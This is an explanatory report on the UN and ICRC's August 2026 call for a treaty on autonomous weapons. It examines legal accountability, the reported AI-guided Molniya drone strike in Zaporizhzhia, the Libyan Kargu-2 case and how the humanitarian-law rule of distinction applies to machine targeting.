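# Accountability and international humanitarian law in the UN's August 2026 warning on autonomous weapons

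## The August 2026 appeal and the law it invokes

On 25 August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), jointly appealed to governments to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapon systems. Once a person activates them, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. The ICRC, based in Geneva, assists victims of war and promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars are fought. Only states, not the ICRC or the Secretary-General, can make rules of war.

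Guterres and Spoljaric warned that the world stood "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines autonomously targeting human beings. They argued that weapons technology had moved further ahead of the rules since they last spoke together on the subject. Advanced technologies on the battlefield already put civilians at greater risk, they said, and autonomous weapons would make matters worse by reducing human control over the use of force. They wanted negotiations to begin at once on a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", and named the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) as the place to decide on this. The CCW is a UN treaty framework that restricts particular kinds of weapon, and the conference met in Geneva in November.

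Guterres and Spoljaric mention accountability only briefly. They warn that if states fail to set specific limits, future generations will inherit a world in which "responsibility for errors and breaches of applicable rules becomes harder to establish". They predict only this added difficulty, and do not claim that nobody is responsible today or that nobody would be in future. They also put errors beside breaches, although the two differ in law. A soldier who mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one after reasonable checks may have made a terrible error without breaking any rule. Nor do they specify whose responsibility they mean. It could be that of the soldier who launched the weapon, the commander who ordered its use, the engineer who built it or the state whose forces fired it, and different rules govern each.

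### The 2023 appeal and its deadline

The two officials had appealed together once before, in their *Joint call* of October 2023, when they urged states to start negotiating a treaty and to finish by 2026. Guterres was still holding to that date in September 2025, according to *A debate moves from fiction to reality*, an article from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC). By August 2026 states had not begun to negotiate. The two officials now hoped negotiations would start that year, and they set no new date for finishing them.

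The earlier text gives details that the August appeal leaves out. In 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, such as those controlled by machine-learning algorithms, meaning software that derives its own rules from data. They also wanted international law to prohibit machines with the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement. For all other autonomous weapons, they proposed limits on where, when and for how long armies may use them, on the types of target and on the amount of force, with a human supervisor always able to step in and switch the weapon off.

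The 2023 and 2026 texts are compatible on accountability. In 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric wrote that "States and individuals remain accountable for any violations"; three years later they feared that responsibility would become harder to establish. Someone can be legally accountable for an unlawful strike even if investigators fail to find out who that is or why the weapon fired.

The two officials also observed in 2023 that, without a specific agreement, states can hold different views about how the general rules apply to these weapons. If governments disagree about what precautions someone must take before using an autonomous weapon, an investigator could know every fact about a strike and still be unable to say whether anyone did wrong. A treaty could settle much of this disagreement, but it would do less about missing facts unless it also required armies to keep records or to field only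 weapons whose behaviour they can explain.

Russia and the United States, among others, have opposed new binding rules on the ground that existing law is sufficient, according to *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report in The Irish Times. How well this argument answers the worry about unclear rules depends on how much guidance the existing rules give in practice. It does not address the worry about missing facts, because a government can find the rules clear and still have no way to reconstruct why a machine fired.

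### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how the weapons covered by the warning work. A person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure such things as heat, shape, movement or electromagnetic signals. The weapon strikes when the readings match its target profile, a stored set of sensor characteristics such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The standard example of such a weapon is a warship's anti-missile defence, which detects an incoming missile and shoots at it without waiting for an order.

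Autonomous weapons do not have to use artificial intelligence (AI). The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because a mine explodes in response to the person or object that triggers it. In its questions and answers on military AI, the ICRC adds that air-defence systems generally run on simple, rule-based software. The organisation is worried about the move towards more complex AI, which may make a weapon's behaviour harder for its users to foresee.

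Software that proposes or ranks targets but leaves the decision to attack to a person is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. For example, a program might sift surveillance data and suggest a building to strike, which a commander then approves or rejects. That program is a decision-support system however sophisticated its AI is. The ICRC treats such software separately and has a different concern about it, that people under time pressure tend to trust a machine's suggestions too readily and may approve them without thinking.

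Some weapons that steer themselves also fall outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. If a person selects a particular vehicle on a screen and a drone then locks on and flies the last stretch alone, the person has chosen the target, so the drone's self-guidance alone does not make it an autonomous weapon. If the same drone flies to an area and attacks the first thing that matches its target profile, it is an autonomous weapon, even though the two attacks might look identical from the ground.

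The difference matters for responsibility because someone who launches an autonomous weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which object or person will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. The user may know the weapon's target profile, the area it will search and how long it will stay active. The ICRC nevertheless rejects the idea that the weapon makes the decision. It argues that a human always decides to launch the weapon, and that humans must judge whether the attack is lawful and answer for that judgement. The position paper does not address whether the law can in fact hold them to account, because it expressly leaves accountability outside its scope.

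### What officials said in Geneva

Alessandra Vellucci, who directs the UN Information Service in Geneva, read the appeal to journalists on the day of its release. Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, then took questions. According to the official record from UN Geneva (2026), Gisel said there was currently no confirmed evidence of anyone using fully autonomous weapons to target people, although he saw events moving that way. He added that autonomous weapons, such as defence weapons on ships, had existed for a long time and had led to casualties among combatants.

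News reports of the briefing differ on whether autonomous weapons have been used in war. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *UN warns world is 'dangerously close' to letting machines autonomously target* (2026), wrote that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed the weapons' use on the battlefield. But Larson (2026), in *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, a report for the news agency AFP, quotes Gisel telling reporters that autonomous weapon systems "are already used in the battlefield". Gisel's own words show that militaries do use autonomous weapons in war but that nobody has confirmed their use against people as such.

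His remark about casualties is consistent with this, because a weapon's target and its victim can differ. A defensive system that shoots down an aircraft may kill the pilot, but its target profile describes an aircraft. An anti-personnel autonomous weapon would have a target profile that describes a human being. The appeal's red line concerns the second kind of weapon, so autonomous attacks can kill people, including civilians, without any army having crossed it. Those deaths still raise the question of responsibility.

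One journalist asked about a reported case in Ukraine in which an AI-guided autonomous weapon had allegedly killed three civilians, apparently the drone strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Neither official would comment on the case. Régimbal said that AI can accompany autonomous weapons but is not the same thing, and Gisel agreed that a weapon can be autonomous without AI. Gisel added that some existing weapons can work either by remote control or autonomously. An investigator examining the wreckage of such a weapon may therefore learn what it could do without learning which mode its operator had chosen.

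Gisel also said the ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. The bans would cover unpredictable systems, whose effects the operator cannot adequately foresee, and systems that target people. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) attributes both proposed bans to Guterres and Spoljaric, but the August appeal does not contain them. They are ICRC policy, which the organisation also set out that month in a working paper for the expert group in Geneva. In that paper, the ICRC (2026) warned that anti-personnel autonomous weapons would endanger wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians, and might spread from war into law enforcement. Guterres has separately called for a ban on machines that take lives without human control. The joint appeal was less specific, and a government could agree to its call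 for "clear prohibitions" while disagreeing about what to prohibit.

### Whether responsibility can vanish

Before the appeal came out, Jaura (2026) made a stronger claim about accountability in *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control*, arguing that responsibility for an autonomous attack can disappear altogether. Ramesh Jaura, a journalist, first published the piece on his Substack newsletter as "When Machines Decide Who Dies". The news service IDN carried it on 18 August, a week before the appeal, with links to a copy dated 11 August and labelled "op-ed". It is therefore commentary on the same debate and cannot be a report of what Guterres and Spoljaric said. Jaura mentions an ICRC appeal but dates it to June 2026. He probably means an ICRC advocacy paper from that month, which urged states to act at the November conference.

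Jaura considers whom a bereaved family might blame. The commander cannot explain why the system selected the victim. The developer might reply that the army used the system in conditions it was not designed for, and the manufacturer might blame whoever operated it. Jaura writes that responsibility can thus "vanish within the chain of humans, institutions and machines". But he adds that IHL does not allow this, because people, not weapons, are responsible. He is therefore describing a practical failure to hold anyone accountable rather than a gap in the law.

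Jaura offers no case in which this has happened, and the chain of excuses is weaker than it looks. Several people can be responsible for the same death, and a manufacturer who successfully blames the operator has identified someone who may be responsible. The commander's inability to explain the strike is no obvious defence either. The ICRC argues in its position paper that a weapon whose user cannot understand, predict or explain its output is indiscriminate by nature, and that using it is comparable to firing blind. If that is right, a commander who pleads ignorance of how the weapon works may be admitting to the original fault of using it at all. It is much less certain that such a fault amounts to a crime, because criminal liability generally depends on what the accused knew and intended.

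Other public figures have described the danger in stronger or weaker terms than Jaura. António Costa, the president of the European Council, told the UN in September 2025 that these weapons threaten "to remove human accountability from decisions of life and death". Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was more restrained before the Human Rights Council in June 2026. He asked states to update their legal frameworks to require human control and "ensure accountability", as AFP reported in Space War's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*. Human rights groups make the narrowest claim, and perhaps the easiest to test. They say, according to Reuters, that after a fatal error by such a weapon it will be harder to hold perpetrators to account in war crimes cases. The August wording is closest to theirs, but it also covers errors that are not crimes.

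Jaura also goes further than the appeal by extending the problem to decision-support systems, which Guterres and Spoljaric do not discuss. He argues that human approval offers little real control when an operator has hundreds of machine-generated recommendations to get through and a few seconds for each. A person who approved a strike in two seconds is easy to identify and may be legally responsible on paper, but it is doubtful that they exercised the judgement for which the law would hold them to account.

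### The rules each of them names

The August appeal concerns breaches of law, but Guterres and Spoljaric name no particular rule in it. They refer to compliance with IHL, to the protections that IHL is meant to guarantee, and to "applicable rules". They do not mention distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, or proportionality, the ban on attacks whose expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. They also do not mention command responsibility, a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, although it is an obvious basis for holding someone to account.

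Gisel was more concrete at the briefing, saying that under IHL humans must decide whether, when and where to use force. UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls* reproduces his remarks on how a situation can change after activation: a combatant may surrender or be wounded, and so gain protection from attack, or civilians may enter the area where the weapon is operating. These are problems of distinction and of precautions, which are the duties to verify targets, choose less harmful means and cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. But Gisel used the word "distinction" only to say how little of it there is in present-day wars. Régimbal spoke more generally of challenges to compliance with IHL and of ethical objections to delegating life-and-death decisions. Only Jaura lists distinction, proportionality and precautions together as legal requirements. He also calls for an unbroken chain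 of human command and accountability, but does not name command responsibility as a legal doctrine.

The appeal gives no argument for its claim that responsibility will be harder to establish. That is not a serious fault in a one-page letter to heads of government, which isn't meant to be a legal brief. But judging the claim requires first asking what the rules require of the people who use these weapons, and who can enforce those rules.

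### Where the law comes from and whom it binds

IHL comes from treaties and custom. The core treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners of war and civilians, and which every state has accepted, according to the ICRC's *What is IHL*. Most of the detailed rules on conducting attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which covers international armed conflicts, chiefly wars between states. The Protocol binds the states that join it, and 175 had ratified it by June 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. Russia and Ukraine are both parties.

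The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but decided in 1986 not to ratify it, as the ILA American Branch (2020), an association of international lawyers, recounts. One concern was that the Protocol might give some non-state armed groups the same combatant privileges as a state's armed forces. Iran and Pakistan also signed without ratifying, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. Several of the world's more active military powers are therefore not parties to the treaty that sets out the rules on attacks most fully.

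Customary law still binds states that have not ratified the Protocol. It consists of rules that states follow in practice because they regard them as legally binding. According to the ICRC's *Treaties and customary law*, it binds all states and all parties to a conflict, and it fills some of the gaps left when a state has not ratified a treaty. The ICRC counts distinction among the customary rules, so the United States must observe it even if it never joins the Protocol. States dispute how much of the Protocol's finer detail has become custom, and that detail may raise the hard questions for a weapon that has to apply rules through software.

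National courts and international tribunals can also try individuals for serious violations of IHL. The permanent international tribunal is the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries people, not states or companies, for war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and aggression. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, generally gives it jurisdiction over war crimes committed by nationals of its member states or by anyone on a member's territory. Russia and the United States are not members. Ukraine has been a member since January 2025, so the court could in principle try a Russian operator or commander for a war crime on Ukrainian soil. But it has no police force and relies on states to make arrests.

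## The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Ivan Fedorov, head of the regional military administration, wrote that evening that a drone had struck the station's grounds and reported two dead and nine injured, among them an eight-year-old boy. The Ukrainian news site Censor.NET quoted his statement in *Ruscists attack Zaporizhzhia with UAV*, which does not mention AI.

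On 24 August, The New York Times published an investigation in which Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators said the drone had selected its final target without a pilot. By then the death toll had risen to three. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, died in hospital, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). The strike also killed two men, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Guterres and Spoljaric did not mention the case in the appeal they released on 25 August.

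In a separate attack on 9 July, another drone hit a petrol station in the city and killed one person, Censor.NET reported in *Occupiers attacked gas station in Zaporizhzhia*.

### The drone and its flight

The weapon was a Molniya, a cheap plywood drone that explodes on impact. The usual model needs a pilot and a radio link, which Ukrainian forces can detect and jam. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes a newer version with a camera and a computer but no control antenna. Ukrainian crews first shot down drones of this type in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). On 3 July Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, warned that a drone detector "no longer saves you" because Russia had begun using them in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia (Levytska,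 *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, 2026).

All reports that draw on the investigation are consistent on most of what happened on 6 July. Operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and it flew in a group of about six drones that emitted no radio signals. It could navigate by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the terrain. Near the station, its software was meant to find a type of object it had learned to recognise, such as a propane tank, and steer the drone into it. But the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded.

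The missing antenna shows that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but not that the drone could select a target, because a drone without a radio might fly to fixed coordinates. Radio silence is even weaker evidence, since some drones are piloted through a fibre-optic cable and emit no radio signal either. Russia was already testing a fibre-optic Molniya in July, according to Euromaidan Press.

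The contents of the computer are better evidence. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the most detailed summary of the technical findings, identifies the computer as an Nvidia Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars and which robot builders use for tasks such as image recognition. Its memory was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could look at the terrain images and read the code, which they said showed what kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack. Such code shows what targets the software looks for, but not how reliably it finds them or how close a match it needs before the drone dives.

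### The crash before the target

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* gives the fullest account of the drone's last moments. It reports that the drone hit the wall on its approach and detonated near people sheltering below, "rather than striking its chosen target". CNN Brasil also reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded early, and adds that the blast scattered shrapnel. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) give similar accounts, although The Insider mentions only a building that the drone failed to get around. All four rely on The New York Times, so they count as one source.

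Meduza's summary leaves out the crash, and Fedorov said on the day that the drone had struck the grounds of the station. His statement is probably compatible with the later account, since an explosion against a neighbouring wall could well have damaged the station and the cars parked there.

If the account of the crash is right, misidentification may have played no part in the three deaths. There is no report that the software mistook a person or a home for a propane tank. As far as has been reported, the drone was flying to the place its operators had picked, to hit the kind of object its developers had trained it to hit. Whether a petrol station is a lawful target is a separate question about the human choice of target.

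The reason the drone hit the building is not publicly known. Its operators may have plotted a route that was too low, or its navigation software may have miscalculated its height or position. Alternatively, the software may have selected a tank as a target and steered straight for it with the building in the way, in which case automatic target selection contributed to the deaths. Autonomy could have contributed even if the recognition software worked perfectly, because a pilot watching live video might have seen the wall in time, although pilots also crash drones into buildings.

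It is also uncertain whether the drone had selected a target before it crashed. Gizmodo writes that it was heading for propane tanks, while dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* says only that they were "likely" its target. The code can show what the drone was able to select, but establishing what it did select would require a record of that flight, such as a log or saved video, and none of these reports mentions one.

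### Who established the facts

Nearly all the technical evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Ukraine is a party to the war and has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. It is also testing weapons of this kind. Meduza notes that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has described Ukrainian trials in Crimea of systems that select targets independently. The findings may still be true, but there is good reason to ask which of them outsiders have checked.

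Some of the AI-equipped drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. Officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two, and the reporters photographed an Nvidia module inside each. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, according to The Insider. This went further than the public evidence in July, when TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed the chip in an earlier Molniya. But Nvidia could only identify the computer, so the claim that its software selected targets still depends on what Ukrainian experts say they read in the code.

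Meduza notes that the newspaper's article does not show the remains of the fatal drone. The reports also differ on where the readable computer came from. Meduza places it in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, Tom's Hardware refers to modules from "this attack" and from intact test drones, and The Insider describes computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Investigators may therefore have inferred the fatal drone's capabilities partly from similar drones. That inference is reasonable for drones of the same model flying together, though a court might want more direct evidence.

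Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the incident when Gizmodo reported on it in August. Nvidia said it does not sell the modules in Russia and cannot track them after sale.

In a September interview summarised in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov said these drones can navigate by camera without a satellite signal and do not need a specific target. He said an operator can give the drone a direction and an example of what a warehouse looks like, then tell it to attack the first one it sees. He was describing the technology in general, not the flight of 6 July. No independent forensic report on the strike appears to have come out by early December 2026.

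### What people chose and what the machine chose

People made most of the choices that led to the deaths. Someone chose a petrol station in a city and sent an armed drone towards it. Developers had decided which objects the software should learn to recognise, and someone had loaded the terrain images the drone needed to navigate. Someone also chose a version with no radio, so nobody could watch its approach or call it off after launch. Commanders were willing to try out an experimental weapon over a city. According to Meduza, Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May.

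On the Ukrainian account, people decided to attack the petrol station, and software apparently selected the final aim point, meaning the particular object at the station that the drone would hit. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told The New York Times that "machines are making decisions to strike", which overstates the software's role in this case.

The people who made these choices probably worked in different places and organisations, and none of the reports names any of them. Preliminary Ukrainian assessments, which Euromaidan Press reported three days after the strike, identify the 50th Varyag brigade as the main user of the AI version, alongside a unit called Rubicon, but do not identify who launched the fatal drone.

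### Was it an autonomous weapon?

If the Ukrainian findings are right, the Molniya had no antenna, so nobody could intervene after launch. This lack of human intervention is one part of the definition of an autonomous weapon system, and the drone would clearly meet it.

Whether the drone selected a target is more debatable. One could argue that a human selected the petrol station as the target and the software only decided where to hit it. That would make the drone more like a guided missile that finds the middle of a ship than a machine that searches for its own targets. The opposing argument is that the software selected the target, because the operator did not mark a particular tank. The developers gave the software a target profile and left it to find a match. Until now, as Meduza explains, armies have used machine vision at scale only to lock onto a target that an operator had already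 chosen.

The second argument is better, because the operator did not know which object the drone would hit, and the ICRC uses this to distinguish autonomous weapons from others. But "fully autonomous" overstates the case. There can't be many propane tanks at one petrol station, so the operator would have known roughly what the drone was going to hit. A drone ordered to attack the first warehouse it sees leaves far more to the software. It would help to know whether this Molniya would have attacked a similar tank on the way, or looked for one elsewhere if there had been none at the station. If so, the operator chose much less than the reports imply.

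### Was it the first?

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. Her claim covers only civilian deaths, but *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths of any kind that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

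There may well have been earlier cases. Gwara Media reports that Russia used another AI-driven drone, the V2U, against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes Ukrainian analysis of captured V2Us that found no parts for communicating with an operator. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that autonomous drones killed two Russian soldiers in a test near Bakhmut about two years ago. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. If the manufacturer is right, that test crossed the moral red line in the August appeal more clearly than the Zaporizhzhia strike did.

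### Why officials would not comment

Régimbal and Gisel could not comment on the case when a journalist raised it on 25 August, and the official record from UN Geneva gives no reason. One likely reason is that the investigation was one day old and neither organisation had said it had examined the wreckage. Another is that the ICRC usually raises suspected violations with the warring parties in private, because it depends on their cooperation to reach prisoners and the wounded.

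Even if all the Ukrainian findings about the strike were correct, they would not contradict Gisel's remark that nobody has confirmed the use of fully autonomous weapons against people. The only reported target is a propane tank, and the people who died were near the drone's path.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known earlier case is from Libya. In 2020, forces of the UN-recognised government drove back fighters loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating fighters and their supply convoys. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, as one of the weapons involved and called it a lethal autonomous weapon system. It said such weapons could attack without a data link to their operator. Many news stories took this to mean that a robot had killed people on its own for the first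 time.

The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do, but gave no evidence that anyone had used it in autonomous mode in a particular attack, and did not attribute any particular death to it. In the same sentence, the panel also mentioned ordinary remotely piloted aircraft as a possible means of attack. STM, which makes the Kargu-2, later said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator gives the command.

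Wreckage could hardly have shown whether a Kargu-2 was operating autonomously, because an operator can also fly one by radio. The Zaporizhzhia evidence is stronger on this point because a Molniya without an antenna has no remote-control mode.

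## Distinction: telling lawful targets from civilians

The Zaporizhzhia drone apparently carried software for recognising propane tanks. Even if that software worked perfectly, it could not determine whether the tanks at a petrol station were a lawful target. That depends on the rule of distinction in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I. Each side in a conflict must always distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct its operations only against military objectives.

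### What makes a target lawful

Article 52 defines a military objective with a two-part test. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An object that fails either part is a civilian object, and nobody may attack it.

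A tank contributes to military action by its nature because it is built for fighting. The ICRC gives examples of objects that contribute in other ways: a hill may do so because of its location, a hotel because troops are using it, and a bridge because enemy forces are about to cross it. The hotel becomes a civilian object again once the troops leave.

Under Article 50, a civilian is anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or a few similar groups, such as organised militias. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A farmer who fires on a patrol loses this protection while doing so and regains it afterwards, although lawyers disagree about exactly when participation starts and stops.

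Article 50(1) of the Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption about people applies only where substantial doubt remains, and does not override a commander's duty to protect their own troops. The United States long denied that customary law contained any such presumption, but in 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

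Recognition software typically handles doubt by scoring how closely an image matches a stored pattern, and someone decides in advance how high the score must be before the weapon fires. A high threshold reduces the risk of mistaking a bus for a tank, but it doesn't help when the software has correctly recognised a bus and nobody knows whether it is carrying soldiers.

### Recognising an object and deciding its status

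Military radars are easy to classify as lawful targets because they contribute to military action by their nature and destroying one nearly always offers a military advantage. A weapon that reliably recognises them will therefore mostly hit lawful targets. It must still distinguish them from airport radars, and destroying a radar that its own side has just captured offers no advantage. But a military radar's legal status is stable enough for a person to assess before launch, which is why the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

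A petrol station that supplies an armoured brigade looks much the same from the air as one that serves commuters. Whether it is a lawful target depends on its use, which an attacker has to learn from surveillance, intercepted messages or informants. That information can go out of date. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying ordinary passengers again by the time of the strike. The bus would match the same target profile whether it was carrying soldiers or civilians.

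The kind of order that Beskrestnov described, in which a drone attacks the first warehouse it finds, is harder still to justify. The operator has not examined any particular warehouse, and most warehouses are civilian. The ICRC considers "sweeping or anticipatory classification" of this kind unlawful, except to some extent for objects that are military by nature.

The gap between appearance and legal status is wider for people. *Targeting people* (2019), a paper from the British campaign group Article 36, points out that sensors pick up "proxy indicators" of human beings, such as contours and gestures, whereas legal status depends on whether someone belongs to an armed force or is taking part in the fighting. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base, which could look the same on camera whatever the thief's motive. If the thief means to help the enemy,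 the theft is direct participation in hostilities, and an attacker may target the thief while it lasts. If the thief means to sell the weapons for personal gain, it is an ordinary crime and the thief keeps full protection.

The best reply to this is that a weapon can hold fire in the difficult cases. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, concedes that lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by mobile phone and people who carry supplies may all be taking part in hostilities in ways that are hard to observe. It suggests that a cautious program would treat them all as civilians and respond only to something visible, such as a person aiming a rifle at friendly troops. Human soldiers facing fighters without uniforms often have to wait for such signs too. This approach would make some autonomous weapons easier to justify, but much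 less useful to an army whose enemies avoid being seen with rifles. The program could also still mistake a civilian for an attacker, for example if the civilian points a gun at a looter near soldiers.

### Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering

A combatant in uniform is normally a lawful target, but Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people who cannot defend themselves because they are wounded, sick or unconscious. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The ban covers anyone the attacker recognises as out of the fight and anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such.

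*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that critics exaggerate the difficulty of recognising surrender. Under the law, surrendering soldiers must make their intention clear, usually by putting down their weapons and raising both hands, and the article maintains that machines can reliably recognise such gestures. The ICRC replies that there is no single agreed sign of surrender. Some states regard a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle and a soldier about to shoulder one may also produce similar sensor readings. Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones, but human pilots were watching the video and could respond.

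Wounded soldiers are harder to classify, because a badly injured soldier who keeps shooting remains a lawful target, while one who has stopped may be unable to signal it. The article relies on a principle from the trial of German generals at Nuremberg after the Second World War, that courts should judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench can see who is helpless, but the pilot of a fast jet making repeated passes over it generally cannot, and the law does not require pilots to do what is impossible. The article concludes that what the law expects of an autonomous weapon's user will likewise depend on the weapon's sensors and its distance from the fighting.

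This works well for a missile fired from far away, but it is less convincing for a small drone with a good camera, which may come as close to a wounded soldier as the infantryman does. Suppose the camera records the soldier lying still without a weapon, but the software has no category for this and the drone attacks. Its user could say that no human had the information, but the user chose a weapon that would collect it without using it. It would be odd if that choice lowered the standard, though Article 41 does not clearly resolve the point.

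Article 40 forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC thinks an army could break this rule by releasing large numbers of anti-personnel weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury, because the army could expect them to keep striking people who were out of the fight.

### Indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks

Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I bans indiscriminate attacks. These are attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, that use a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one, or that use a weapon or method whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. An attacker can break this rule with almost any weapon. Firing a rifle blindly into a crowded market is an indiscriminate attack, even though a rifle is a lawful weapon.

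A weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if the fault lies in the weapon itself. According to the ICRC, users must be able to employ it lawfully in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. A drone whose software changes its own targeting during a mission in ways its user cannot foresee would probably fail this test anywhere. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes confuses tanks with bulldozers could pass, because an army might intend to use it only where there are no bulldozers.

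Views differ on whether the army may lawfully use the weapon near bulldozers. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against military vehicles when the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* is more permissive, arguing that the attack may be lawful even though the weapon may mistake a civilian machine for a target, if destroying the enemy's armour is important enough, the risk to civilians is small enough in comparison, and no more discriminating weapon is available.

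The article defends this with an imaginary enemy headquarters in a city. The building usually has between five and ten civilian staff inside, and a precision bomb would kill everybody there. An armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill all the soldiers. It would also kill between three and five civilians by mistaking mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The author argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, since it does less harm to the same people. A critic could object that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, while the drone picks them out one by one. The author answers that only people can carry out attacks, and that the person who launched the drone was attacking the headquarters.

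The strength of this answer depends on what counts as one attack. If the attack is the whole operation against the building, the dead secretaries are incidental casualties, as they would be with the bomb. But the ICRC treats each occasion on which a weapon selects and strikes a particular person or object as a separate attack, which begins when someone activates the weapon. On that view, the drone's user has launched several attacks on civilians, and the comparison with the bomb does not support the answer. The ICRC acknowledges that views on this differ.

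This argument is most plausible for a single building. Applying it to a whole district would be dangerous, because an army could call the district the target and every mistake inside it incidental. Article 51(5)(a) limits this somewhat by forbidding bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as one.

### The same accuracy in two places

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on where a weapon is used. Suppose its software correctly flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. An army uses it on a busy road where 20 out of 1,000 vehicles are military, and then against a large armoured force where 800 out of 1,000 are.

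| Illustrative figures for 1,000 vehicles | Busy road | Armoured force |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 20 | 800 |
| Military vehicles flagged (95%) | 19 | 760 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 980 | 200 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged (2%) | 19.6 | 4 |
| Civilian share of all flagged vehicles | about 51% | about 0.5% |

On the road, about half of the vehicles that the software flags are civilian. The software is equally accurate in both places, but the road has so many civilian vehicles that even a 2% error rate produces many false targets. To bring the civilian share down to 1%, the software would have to flag only about one civilian vehicle in 5,000, a hundredfold improvement. The developers could raise the threshold for a match, but the weapon would then miss more military vehicles.

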